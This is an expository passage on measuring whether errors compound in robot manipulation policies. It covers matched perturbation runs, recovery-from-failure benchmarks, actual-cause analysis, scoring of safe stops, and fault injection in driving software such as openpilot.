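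Huang and colleagues use a language model more sparingly. Fixed rules first classify the failures that the simulator's records can settle. The model then classifies the rest from the video and the history of actions, but it cannot overturn the rules, and people decide the cases it marks as uncertain. Physical execution was the largest group of failures in all three systems they diagnosed, at 37% to 55%. The group most relevant to compounding, at 6% to 11%, consisted of failures that arose because the system did not check or respond to the result of an earlier action. But the method records only the first error from which a run could not recover. If three small errors each made the next more likely, and the run could have recovered from the first two but not the third, only the third would be recorded.

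Labellers can also disagree about where a chain begins. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude label failed runs of software agents, including 88 in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the people had. They could both be right, because the people were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude was looking for the first deviation that contributed to it. A robot's failure could count as a chain of two errors under the first definition and five under the second, so the labelling instructions have to specify which to use.

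A run can also end for reasons unrelated to the robot. In the Embodied First Exam, a content filter at the model's provider cut off 161 of the failed attempts, and the researchers left these out of their analysis of failure stages. Had they been included, a labeller might have invented a physical cause from the last few seconds of video.

Knowing how a run ended can also bias the labeller. Suppose a robot makes the same number of small slips in successful and failed runs, but the labeller searches the failed runs more thoroughly and finds 90% of their slips, compared with 30% in the successful runs. Slips will then appear three times as common before a failure, and the log will seem to show compounding. To prevent this, the engineer can cut each video into short clips that stop before the outcome, mix the clips from successful and failed runs, and have people label a sample to check the model's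 labels.

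## Introducing one error and comparing matched runs

It is often impossible to tell from run logs whether one mistake caused the next or a hard scene caused both. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing matched runs. If someone knocks over a cup in one run of each pair, and the robot then fails more often in those runs, the knock caused the additional failures.

### The procedure

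1. Choose the cases, the errors and the hypotheses before running anything.
2. Run the robot without an error and record every action.
3. Start again from the same state and replay the recorded actions up to a chosen moment.
4. Introduce one error.
5. Return control to the policy and let it continue.
6. Run null controls.

Choosing hypotheses before collecting the test data helps prevent researchers from overinterpreting a chance result. Pakdamansavoji formed six hypotheses for CALVIN-MAX from a trial set of 672 cases, then fixed them and the analysis code before running new cases. The main effect was 9.3 percentage points in the trial set and 6.0 in the new cases. Such a drop is normal because people tend to base hypotheses on the effects that look largest in their first data.

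A fixed rule should also determine when to introduce the error. CALVIN-MAX introduces most changes when the gripper first comes within 6 cm of its target. An experimenter who chose each moment by eye might pick times when the robot already looked unsteady, which could exaggerate the error's effect.

When the policy takes over after the replay, it needs the memory and queued actions it had at the same moment in the first run. If it chooses its actions partly at random, both runs should use the same random numbers.

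The scoring also needs checking, because a scoring program can count the introduced change as the robot's own work. CALVIN compares the scene with how it looked when the instruction began, so if the experimenter moves a block by 6 cm, the program may record a successful push. A change can also break the scoring of a task that the robot is doing well. In an early version of CALVIN-MAX, pushing the arm while it carried a block seemed to lower one policy's score by 63 points. After Pakdamansavoji corrected the scoring, the drop was only 1 point. To catch such problems, the experimenter can introduce the change, hold the robot still and confirm that the program doesn't record a completed task.

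Null controls can reveal disturbances caused by the procedure itself. Of the 293 in CALVIN-MAX, 283 matched the original run exactly from start to finish. The other ten diverged because the code that introduces a change also makes the simulator recalculate which objects are touching. Without that step, all ten matched as well. A null control should therefore run the same code that introduces a real error, since a control that skipped it would have matched perfectly and hidden the disturbance.

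### What a change in the middle of a task costs

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this design on fourteen policies, with 8,000 pairs of simulated runs for each. In one run of every pair, something changed as the gripper approached its target and stayed changed until the run ended. There were eight kinds of change, such as a moved object, a shifted camera or a new obstacle. All fourteen policies did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points.

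The pairs give more information than the two success rates. These are the results for MolmoAct2, the policy that did best after a change:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without it** | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| **Fails without it** | 264 | 1,309 |

Its success rate fell by 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%. The change caused 1,336 of the 6,427 runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, or 20.8%. Another 264 runs succeeded only with the change, which partly offset those failures in the overall success rate. Another policy, SmolVLA, had the smallest drop, at 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without the change and lost more than half of those successes.

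Two success rates can be equal even when many individual outcomes differ. The HiMem-WAM policy succeeded in 72.5% of runs with the original camera view and 72.6% when the camera shifted mid-task. With the shift, 66 of 1,000 runs changed from success to failure and 67 changed from failure to success. Null controls, which repeat the runs without a shift, would help establish how many of these reversals would have happened anyway.

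The changed scene may just be harder to work in, so the losses don't show that errors compound. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues shifted the camera before the first action instead of mid-task. The policy X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original view, 12.4% when the camera shifted mid-task, and 1.3% when it shifted before the first action. The new view was therefore enough to make most runs fail, whenever it appeared. But a robot that starts with a different view also moves differently from the first step, so these runs already differ from the others before the point of the mid-task shift.

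Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies executed between observations. In all 18 settings, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower when the scene changed than when it didn't. Since the drop persisted even when the policies observed the scene more often, queued actions based on an outdated view can't fully explain it.

### Separating the change from its timing

CALVIN-MAX adds a third run that shares its history with the other two. Each case has a chain of five instructions and one change, which affects one of the instructions. The three runs are identical until that instruction begins:

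- **Base:** nothing changes.
- **Pre:** the change is already in place when the instruction begins.
- **Mid:** the same change arrives while the robot is carrying out the instruction.

Let Y be 1 if the robot completes the affected instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the change then splits into two parts:

Y(Mid) − Y(Base) = [Y(Pre) − Y(Base)] + [Y(Mid) − Y(Pre)]

The first bracket is the effect of working in the changed world, and the second is the effect of the change happening partway through a movement. The equation is always true because Y(Pre) cancels out. It is informative because Pre and Mid have the same history and the same change, and differ only in when the change happens.

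Pakdamansavoji ran ten policies on 1,526 new cases each. Of these, 1,377 involved the same eight kinds of change as LIBERO-MAX, and the rest were disturbances to the robot itself. The eight changes reduced success on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 points, depending on the policy. Averaged over the ten policies, the equation comes out as:

−6.9 = −9.3 + 2.4

These averages include cases in which the change did not take place, for example because the robot had already failed at an earlier instruction. The change took place in only 45% to 81% of cases, depending on the policy, so the average loss in those cases was larger.

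The positive last term means that a change did less damage when it arrived mid-motion than when it was there from the start. This was true mainly of changes to what the robot could see, such as noise in the camera image, which did 5.4 points less damage when they arrived mid-motion. For moved objects, obstacles and disturbances to the robot, timing made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 0.9).

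This is probably because the robot had already made progress. In one case, it was at a light switch when its view deteriorated, and it turned off the light within 15 steps. When the view was poor from the start, it still hadn't turned off the light after 100 steps. To test this explanation, Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction but left the change in place. All ten policies then did worse than in the Mid run, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. Only three closely matched their Pre results, partly because the robot had fewer steps left after the reset.

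An early error may do more damage than the same error just before the robot finishes, so an experimenter who introduces errors at only one moment could get a misleading answer. Testing only one strength of error could also mislead. In tests with camera noise from a quarter to four times the standard amount, a policy called FLOWER lost almost nothing at the weakest levels, 5 points at the standard level, 15 at double and 52 at four times.

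The obvious explanation for a robot's failure after a change can also be wrong. When a block moved, the gripper turned toward the new position within a few steps, whether or not the run succeeded. It came within 3 cm of the old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so continuing to reach for the old position does not explain most of them.

### Why failing the next instruction isn't proof

The policies in CALVIN-MAX also did worse on the instruction after the affected one. When both the Base and Mid runs had completed the affected instruction, the success rate on the next one was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points lower in Mid, depending on the policy. The odds of failure were 1.95 times as high on the next instruction and 1.67 times as high on each later one. At first sight, the error seems to spread from one instruction to the next.

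However, the eight main changes stayed in place until the end, so the robot may simply have faced the same difficulty twice. As the earlier figures showed, success on the next instruction was about as low when the change had been there from the start. Separating the kinds of change reveals one possible exception:

| Kind of change | Cost when there from the start | Extra cost of arriving mid-motion |
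|---|---|---|
| To what the robot sees | 9.7 points | None detected |
| To objects, obstacles or the robot | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |

The 2.2 points (interval 0.3 to 4.0) could mean that a robot interrupted mid-motion leaves the scene in a worse state for the next task. But Pakdamansavoji did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating on new cases.

The comparison also covers only runs where the robot completed the affected instruction. CALVIN ends a chain at the first failure, so it doesn't test how the robot would handle the next instruction after failing one. If the worst disruptions tend to cause immediate failure, the remaining runs are the milder cases, and the comparison could understate how far errors spread.

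### Pushes and dropped blocks

A brief disturbance is a better test of compounding, because only its consequences remain when the robot begins the next stage. CALVIN-MAX includes two such disturbances. In one, the gripper suddenly moves 5 or 10 cm sideways, along with anything it is holding. In the other, a block slips from the gripper onto the table.

| | Cases in which it happened, per policy | Average loss in those cases | 95% interval |
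|---|---|---|---|
| Arm push | 55 to 87 of 100 | 5.6 points | 2.7 to 8.8 |
| Lost grasp | 11 to 26 of 49 | 4.9 points | 1.7 to 8.5 |

These losses are small, given that a robot that drops its block must find it and pick it up again. The policies could evidently correct most errors of this size, because the losses would be far larger if these errors usually grew until the robot failed.

But the table gives success only on the instruction during which the disturbance happened. To test whether the error spreads, we need to know what happened next. The next-instruction comparison covered 6,518 cases, including 679 of these, but Pakdamansavoji gives a separate result only for the other changes. So we don't yet know whether a robot that recovers from a push or a drop is more likely to fail at its next task, although the data to answer this exist.

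A push from outside also differs from an error the policy makes itself. A push may leave the policy's estimate of a block's position correct, whereas a policy that misestimates the position may keep doing so. Tests that start from naturally occurring failure states avoid this problem.

### A fourth run that repairs the scene

Even a brief error can leave objects in the wrong places and false information in the policy's memory or the planner's log. A fourth run could separate these effects, though the design below is a proposal rather than an established method.

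The experimenter introduces the error as before and lets the robot continue to the end of the stage. Then the experimenter moves the arm and all the objects to where they were at the end of that stage in the baseline run, leaves the policy's memory and the log unchanged, and lets the robot continue. If later failures become as rare as in the baseline, the error was affecting later stages through the physical scene. If they stay as common as in the unrepaired run, the cause is something the repair didn't change, such as a false log entry or lost time.

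Repairing everything would be uninformative in CALVIN, because the policy's memory resets at each instruction and every instruction has its own step limit. After a full repair, nothing would remain to carry the error. A partial repair would be more useful. With a displaced camera, for example, there are two possible reasons for failures on the next instruction, and the experimenter could vary them separately:

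| | Arm and objects as in the baseline | Arm and objects as the error run left them |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera back in place** | Baseline run | Measures the effect of the scene alone |
| **Camera still displaced** | Measures the effect of the camera alone | Error run |

If the robot performs normally once the camera is moved back, the changed view was causing the failures. If it still fails just as often, the cause is how the robot's earlier actions changed the scene.

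The repair needs its own null control, in which the experimenter goes through the same procedure in a baseline run and puts everything back exactly where it was. The repair should happen at a fixed point in every error run, including those where the robot failed the stage, so that the comparison isn't restricted to successful runs. This works only if the test continues after the first failure. In simulation, the experimenter can even replace a broken glass. The difference between the repaired and unrepaired runs would then measure how much the breakage affected the rest of the task, although the breakage still counts as harm.

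In the closest existing test, which was small, Pakdamansavoji moved a block and put it back ten steps later. X-VLA lost 30.2 points when the block stayed in its new position and 11.6 when it was put back. With only 43 cases, the interval for the 11.6-point loss runs from 0 to 23.8, so it isn't clear whether the move still affected performance after it was reversed. For the other two policies, the benefit of putting the block back was too small to distinguish from chance.

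One of these two, MoDE, lost 4.4 points when the block was away for two steps and 15.6 when it was away for twenty. But after twenty steps, the robot was often touching the block, and in 7 to 10 of each policy's cases the block never went back, so the larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that the error grew while it was left uncorrected.

### Working through 400 pairs

Suppose an experimenter runs 400 pairs in simulation. In one run of each pair, the robot's gripper receives a 5 cm push during the second stage of a task. The outcome is whether the robot completes the whole task. These invented results show how the analysis works:

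| | Error run succeeds | Error run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline run succeeds** | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| **Baseline run fails** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The success rate falls from 90% to 78%, a loss of 12 percentage points. This equals the difference between the counts of the two kinds of mismatched pair divided by the total number of pairs, or (60 − 12)/400. The 328 pairs in which both runs had the same result affect the loss only by adding to that total.

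To check whether the loss could be chance, we look at the 72 mismatched pairs. If the push made no difference, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, so we would expect about 36 of each kind. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from an even split:

(60 − 12)² ÷ (60 + 12) = 32

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 32 less than once in ten million. The standard error of the loss is:

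√(60 + 12 − (60 − 12)²/400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.020

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. If the experimenter had compared 400 baseline runs with 400 unrelated error runs, the same success rates would have given an interval of about 7 to 17 points. Getting the narrower interval without matching would take about 630 runs of each kind.

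This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose they come from 100 kitchens with four pairs each, and that all four pairs from a kitchen have the same result. The experimenter then has only 100 independent results. The loss is still 12 points, but the interval widens to about 4 to 20, and McNemar's statistic drops to 8. Real results will usually fall between these extremes. Pakdamansavoji handled this by resampling whole chains of instructions. In this example, the experimenter would draw 100 kitchens at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the loss, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these losses gives the interval.

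A statistically clear loss is not by itself evidence of compounding. In 45 of the 60 pairs that went from success to failure, the robot may never have corrected the push. In the other 15, it may have finished the second stage and then failed at the fourth. Only those 15 could be cases of an error spreading from one stage to another. The experimenter should therefore record the stage of each failure and make a second table with harm as the outcome.

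### Following an error through later phases

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, examined how the effect of an early error develops. They ran one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on 30 simulated tasks. For each task, they divided a successful run into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed. The policy had four inputs: a camera facing the robot, a camera on its wrist, measurements of the arm's position, and the written instruction.

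The researchers could replace any input during any phase with something uninformative, such as an average image or a blank instruction. The policy then kept acting, and each new camera image showed the scene its actions had produced. To measure how much each input mattered, the researchers started with all inputs replaced, restored them one at a time in random order, and recorded how success changed each time. They repeated this for 128 random orders and averaged the changes for each input to estimate its Shapley value.

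In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. The same camera fault could therefore be harmless early in a task and cause it to fail later, or the reverse.

Kim and Park also measured how far the gripper was from its position in the original run. When a later input seemed able to make up for the loss of an earlier one, the average distance grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm over the run. The other inputs were normal, and the affected input was normal again in later phases, so a continuing deviation is better evidence that an error spreads through the physical scene than the CALVIN-MAX result, where the change never ended.

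It is weaker evidence that the robot drifts further and further off course, because the measurement compares positions at the same moment. A gripper that moves at 10 cm per second and is one second late will be 10 cm from where it was at that moment in the original run, even if it follows the same path. An experimenter can distinguish delay from drift by also measuring the distance to the nearest point on the original path.

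A large deviation doesn't always matter, either. In 62.5% of the same group of cases, the later input helped the robot complete its task even though the gripper did not return to its original path. The gripper returned toward its path in half of the control cases, where the two inputs were largely unrelated. Tests therefore need to record distance from the path and task success separately.

One of the study's headline results is that later inputs contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when an early input was missing, 8.2 points instead of 2.5. This is less informative than it seems, because Kim and Park calculated it for pairs of inputs they had selected for showing that pattern, which made some increase inevitable. A check of 38 pairs in new conditions still found an average increase of 6.6 points, though the effect was less consistent from pair to pair.

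### Causes with a backup

Each link in the Uber and Cruise crashes was tested by asking whether the outcome would have changed if that link had been different. If so, the link is a "but-for" cause. Ko (2026) points out in *From Concepts to Actual Causes* that this test can miss a real cause when something else would have produced the same failure.

In Ko's example, a policy drives a robot at 1 metre per second toward a person 2 metres away. One part of the policy detects the person, which should make the robot brake, but a second part suppresses braking during a task. A third part, the drive, speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. The robot fails if it comes within 30 cm of the person.

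| Change to the policy | When the robot comes within 30 cm |
|---|---|
| None | After 1.7 seconds |
| Suppression removed for the first step only | After 1.8 seconds |
| Suppression removed throughout | After 3.3 seconds |
| Suppression removed and drive held idle | It doesn't |

The suppression was the reason the robot failed to brake in the original run. The drive was idle in that run because the robot never slowed down, and it became active only when removing the suppression made the robot brake. Someone who removed only the suppression would find that the robot still reached the person, and might wrongly conclude that suppression wasn't the problem.

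Ko therefore uses a broader definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Something is an actual cause if changing it, while keeping certain other parts as they were in the original run, would have prevented the failure. The suppression is a cause under this definition, because changing it while holding the drive idle, as it originally was, lets the robot stop. Its "degree of responsibility" is 1 divided by the number of parts that have to be changed or held fixed, which is 1/2 here and would be 1/11 for a cause with ten backups.

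The example also shows why an experiment should follow the run to its end. Removing the suppression for one step made the policy brake fully at that step, so a researcher who checked only the next action would have thought the repair worked. The example also shows why repairs need testing in combination. In the Cruise crash, correcting either of two errors would probably have kept the car still, but Ko's robot needs both changes. Ko's example is a toy model with three parts, and Ko reports no experiments on a real policy. Finding the right combination among millions of parts in a large network would be very difficult.

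### When a counterfactual is unrealistic

Holding a part fixed can create a situation that would never otherwise occur. In Ko's example, the drive always responds when the robot slows down, so a slow robot with an idle drive is impossible under the original policy. The test identifies a cause, but the robot could not have behaved that way on its own. Ko proposes that a change to a policy's internal state is realistic only if some sequence of observations could have produced it.

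Changes to inputs and to the physical scene can also be unrealistic. No camera would produce the average image that Kim and Park used, so the policy may have failed because the image was strange rather than because it lacked information. When they repeated part of the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images, the importance rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. The arm push in CALVIN-MAX is unrealistic because the simulator moves the arm instantly to its new position and sets its speed to zero. A physical arm would pass through the space between and might hit something.

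An experimenter can reduce this problem by taking the errors from the robot's own logs. If the gripper usually misses by 1 to 3 cm, pushes of that size will give a better estimate of what happens after an ordinary mistake than a 10 cm push. Larger pushes are still useful for finding how large a deviation must be before the policy stops correcting it, but they don't measure how often the robot deviates that far on its own.

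## Testing whether a robot recovers after a failure

An error can affect a later stage only if the robot hasn't corrected it by then, so recovery largely determines whether errors spread. CALVIN-MAX used arm pushes and dropped blocks to test recovery from errors that an experimenter caused. Researchers can also test recovery by starting a policy from states that policies reached through their own failures.

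### Starting from real failures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 such states. They ran six policies on 130 simulated LIBERO tasks without disturbing them. A vision-language model estimated from video when each failed run had gone wrong, and the researchers took the positions of the robot and objects at that moment from the simulator. The model also sorted the failures into four levels, and four experienced robot operators checked its decisions:

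1. **Retry the action.** The gripper missed a bowl, but the bowl hasn't moved.
2. **Adapt the action.** A coffee pot has fallen over, and the robot has to grasp it from a different angle.
3. **Restore the object.** A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, and the robot has to reposition it before continuing.
4. **Clear an obstruction.** A bowl that isn't part of the task blocks the way to a wine bottle.

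The researchers then tested six policies, with ten attempts per state and up to 520 steps per attempt. Before each attempt, they moved loose objects by up to 2 cm. The gripper started open in half the attempts and fully closed in the other half. These changes meant that the starting states only approximated the original failures. For example, a robot that had failed by picking up the wrong object would drop it if the gripper started open.

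The main measure is the recovery success rate:

recovery success rate = attempts that complete the original task ÷ all attempts

The table shows the average of the six policies' rates.

| Task group | Retry | Adapt | Restore object | Clear obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (one bowl in different places) | 24% | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| Object (different objects into a basket) | 38% | 35% | 24% | 5% |
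| Goal (different goals in one scene) | 47% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| LIBERO-100 (100 varied tasks) | 23% | 15% | 13% | 0% |

Clearing an obstruction was the hardest level in every group, though it also had the fewest examples. Results from ordinary starts predicted recovery poorly. On LIBERO-100, Wan2-Policy scored 14.4 points higher than GR00T N1.5 from ordinary starts but 5.0 points lower after failures.

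### Does one failure make the next more likely?

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO attempts but only 23.0% of those that began from failure states. Failures come disproportionately from hard scenes, where a robot would succeed less often than usual even if it started over. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that errors compound.

Liu and colleagues partly address this by comparing states from before and after the failure. In one example, they saved a failed run every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. It completed the task from the two states before the failure and from none of the later ones. They measure the loss as recovery degradation:

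recovery degradation = 1 − (success after the failure ÷ success before it)

| Task group | Before the failure | After the failure | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.0% | 6.7% | 55% |
| Object | 38.3% | 5.0% | 87% |
| Goal | 35.5% | 4.0% | 89% |
| LIBERO-100 | 26.2% | 0.3% | 99% |

They conclude that failures cause "compounding distribution shifts", meaning that unsuccessful actions push the robot into less and less familiar states. But the policies succeeded in only 15% to 38% of attempts before the failure, so these cases were already unusually hard. The success rate after a failure also depends on how failure is defined. Liu and colleagues count a state as a failure only if the policy could not complete the task by carrying on as before, and treat the rest as normal variation. This excludes many errors the policy could have handled, which lowers the success rate after a failure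 even if most errors do little damage.

The choice of failures can greatly affect the result. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a policy completed 56.3% of LIBERO attempts after failures that the researchers introduced. The two results also come from different policies, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the failures.

A matched comparison would be more convincing:

1. Choose scenes and moments by a fixed rule, without checking which runs fail.
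2. Create two versions of each moment. In one, a bowl lies on its side, as it did after failures in earlier runs. In the other, the bowl is upright and everything else is the same.
3. Run the policy many times from both versions, with the same number of steps.
4. Record errors at every later stage, as well as whether the robot completes the task.

A lower success rate with the fallen bowl would show that the failure caused some of the later difficulty, but that difficulty might only be the extra work of righting the bowl. To check this, the experimenter could run a third set of trials and right the bowl after the policy has tried to, as in the repair test described earlier. If the robot still makes more errors in later stages than it does in the upright version, the failure has affected more than the bowl.

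In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) already use part of this design. They divide each test into normal, error and recovery phases, and score recovery only after confirming that the error took effect. Adding matched runs without the error would provide the missing comparison.

### Shorter chunks and better training data

Liu and colleagues also varied how many actions the policies executed before processing another image, from 4 to 32 (0.2 to 1.6 seconds at 20 actions per second). In all four task groups, recovery became less common as this number rose, and the largest drops generally came at the highest settings. Executing more actions between images can in theory limit the growth of gripper errors, but it also delays the robot's response to an object that has moved.

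The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper describes policies that always predict eight actions at a time, so it is unclear how they could execute 32. An experimenter should also test the same chunk lengths from ordinary starts. If success falls just as much there, long chunks are hurting the policy's performance in general, not its recovery in particular.

Training on demonstrations of recovery raised recovery rates only slightly. Four people recorded 3,184 demonstrations of steering the simulated robot out of 413 failure states. The researchers kept these states out of the test. After training on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations, GR00T N1.5's recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 23.0% to 25.4%. (The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's starting rate as 20.8%, but the paper's results by task group average 23.0%.) Success rates from ordinary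 starts changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers also froze part of the network during retraining, so the extra data may not explain the whole change.

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit with a better control. It compared policies trained with 50 extra demonstrations of correcting each type of error against policies trained with 50 extra demonstrations of normal work. Across five simulated tasks, the corrections raised the success rate of the VLA π0 from 31.6% to 40.8%, and that of π0-FAST from 11.8% to 20.8%. Because the amount of data was the same, this supports the theory that policies struggle after errors partly because their training data doesn't cover those situations.

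The full CARE system also has a monitor that checks the positions of the gripper and objects at key moments. If a grasp or placement has gone wrong, the monitor makes the policy adjust or repeat the action. Xiao and colleagues compared CARE with a rollback, which restored the scene to how it was at the end of the previous stage and let the policy continue normally. On three simulated tasks, π0 succeeded in 39.7% of runs alone, 45.7% with rollback and 64.0% with CARE.

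The small gain from the rollback suggests that the policy often failed again from a good state. If most failures had resulted from damage done by a recent error, undoing that damage should have helped more. However, a rollback can't remove an error already present at the end of the previous stage.

### Recovery on other robots

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap robot arm with imprecise motors. Each policy attempted each of four tasks 20 times, for a total of 320 physical episodes. The best policy, π0.5, recovered from 8 of 26 failures (30.8%), and the worst, SmolVLA, from 1 of 31 (3.2%). If these failures were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 50% and 1% to 16%.

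The policies faced different failures, but their ranking was similar when they attempted the same task. While packing snacks into a box, π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 failures and a policy called Wall-X from 5 of 17. SmolVLA and an older type of policy, ACT, recovered from none of their 33 failures. The counts are harder to interpret because Yu and Qiu define every failure as an opportunity to recover, yet list only 7 opportunities for ACT on a colour-sorting task that it failed 20 times.

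*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated arm controlled by Python code that a language model writes. In the closed-loop version, the model receives new images every 50 steps and rewrites the code. In the open-loop version, it writes the code once. The closed-loop version completed 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%), and the open-loop version completed 2 (3.5%), with one episode per task.

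Recovery probably explains some of this gap. In a larger set of runs with the closed-loop version, 55 episodes included a failed grasp, and the robot later lifted the object in 15 of them (27.3%). Naouali and colleagues put the open-loop recovery rate at zero "by construction", but both versions receive fresh object positions at every step, so a program written once could also detect a failed grasp and try again. Under the prompt, the model's code only needs to handle the next phase of the task. If the open-loop version had the same prompt, it may have failed because it was not asked to write code for the later phases.

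Xiao and colleagues tested CARE on a pair of physical SO-101 arms, with 100 trials of each of four tasks. It raised π0's average success rate from 30.8% to 50.0% and π0-FAST's from 18.8% to 31.3%. These trials measured completed tasks and did not count opportunities to recover. CARE can raise the success rate without a recovery, because it sometimes corrects the gripper's position before a grasp fails. CARE's recovery rates come from a separate test in simulation.

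| Experiment | Opportunity to recover | What counts as recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simulated | Each start from a failure state | Completing the original task | 23.0% for OpenVLA-OFT |
| Yu and Qiu, physical | Each recorded failure during a run | Restoring a valid state and resuming the task | 3.2% to 30.8% |
| Naouali and colleagues, simulated | Each episode with a failed grasp | Lifting the object later | 27.3% |
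| Xiao and colleagues, simulated | Each start from a newly generated failure state | Fixing the immediate problem in time | 57.2% for simple failures and 21.2% for complex ones, with π0 and CARE |

A robot that drops a cup, picks it up and then puts it in the wrong place would count as recovering in the last three experiments but not in the first. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the systems.

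### When another attempt makes matters worse

Retrying makes sense when the failed action changed nothing, but it can make matters worse when each attempt moves something. In one LIBERO-Recover run, a policy kept reaching for a wine bottle behind a bowl and hit the bowl, which made recovery harder. Naouali and colleagues report that near misses sometimes nudged the object and used up the remaining time. Repeated attempts can also damage the robot or the table.

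An experimenter could measure the effect of retrying with pairs of matched runs that differ only after a failed attempt. The robot tries again in one run and holds still for the same length of time in the other. A human operator then takes over any unfinished run. If fewer tasks eventually succeed in the runs with the extra attempt, retrying did more harm than good.

Each retry adds another chance of harm, even if the failed attempts before it left the scene unchanged. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of completing the task and a 5% chance of injuring someone, and otherwise changes nothing. The run ends when the robot succeeds, injures someone or reaches its limit on attempts.

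| Limit on attempts | Completes the task | Injures someone | Stops without doing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 3 | 62% | 10% | 27% |
| None | 86% | 14% | 0% |

The robot with no limit on attempts has the best completion rate, but it injures someone almost three times as often as the robot that stops after one attempt. This difference arises only because it makes more attempts. If each failed attempt also made the next one more dangerous, the injury rate would be even higher.

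### Scoring a safe stop

None of the four experiments gives credit for stopping safely. In CARE, for example, a robot that uses up its permitted retries counts as having failed, whether or not it has put down what it was carrying. *ReCoVLA* (2026) gives partial credit for progress toward recovery, but a robot can make progress and still end up in a dangerous position.

A robot that stops safely may be unable to finish its task, so a safe stop doesn't count as recovery. But it can keep an error from causing harm, so it needs its own definition before the test begins. For an arm, the definition might require that the gripper isn't pressing on anyone, that any load rests on a stable surface, and that nothing moves for 30 seconds. The last condition matters because a stop can be too brief to help, as in the Cruise crash. A two-legged humanoid needs a different definition, since cutting its power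 could make it fall on someone.

Testers should record two results for each run, whether the robot completed the task and whether it ended safely, ended in a hazardous state or caused harm. For example, a robot that puts down a mug of hot tea and calls for help has not completed its task but has ended safely. Reporting both results keeps a robot that stops at the slightest difficulty from looking better than it is, because its very low completion rate will appear beside its safe endings.

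## Injecting faults into self-driving software

Tests of robot arms often introduce an error in the physical scene, such as a dropped block, but tests of self-driving cars more often introduce one in the software, by changing the numbers that one module passes to the next. Engineers call this fault injection, although many of these tests skip the fault (such as a dirty camera) and insert the error it would produce (such as an undetected pedestrian). Engineers can then follow the error from module to module and find where it stops.

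### The steps of a campaign

A campaign is a large set of these tests, usually in simulation:

1. Run each driving scenario repeatedly without a fault, to learn how much the results vary anyway.
2. Choose where to inject the fault.
3. Choose its type, when it starts and how long it lasts.
4. Run the scenario with the fault and check that it became active. A fault that should start when the car gets close to another vehicle may never start.
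5. Record whether the car's commands changed, whether a hazard or collision followed, and when.

There are several places to inject a fault:

- At the sensors, *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that delays the data or shifts the recorded position and angle of a sensor. The rig can also flip bits in the processors.
- At the perception output, an engineer can delete a real vehicle from the list of detected objects or add one that doesn't exist.
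- At the planner, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records a car's actions on a clear road and replays them with an obstacle in the way, to imitate a missed detection.
- At the actuators, an engineer can set the throttle, brake or steering command to its maximum.

Hazard rates from different injection points aren't comparable. A sensor fault has to get past every later check before it affects how the car moves, whereas a false throttle command skips most of those checks.

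### Faulty inputs to a driver-assistance system

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) describes an early test of openpilot, open-source software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers corrupted the software's camera, radar, speed and steering data in five simulated scenarios. They used the hazard analysis method from the *STPA Handbook* to choose dangerous moments to inject the faults, such as when the car was less than two or three seconds behind another vehicle and getting closer. Each fault lasted as long as those conditions did.

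Of 5,640 planned faults, 3,678 became active. Almost all of these (99.4%) changed the car's commands, but only 1,316 (35.8%) led to a hazard, in which the car got too close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane. The rate depended heavily on the type of fault. Errors in the predicted lane position led to a hazard 99.8% of the time, while errors in the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead never did, because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that distance.

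When the faults started at random times instead, 29.0% led to a hazard. Most of the gap between the random and guided tests arises because they contained different mixtures of active faults. Applying the hazard rate for each type of fault in the guided tests to the mixture in the random tests gives 31.4%. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

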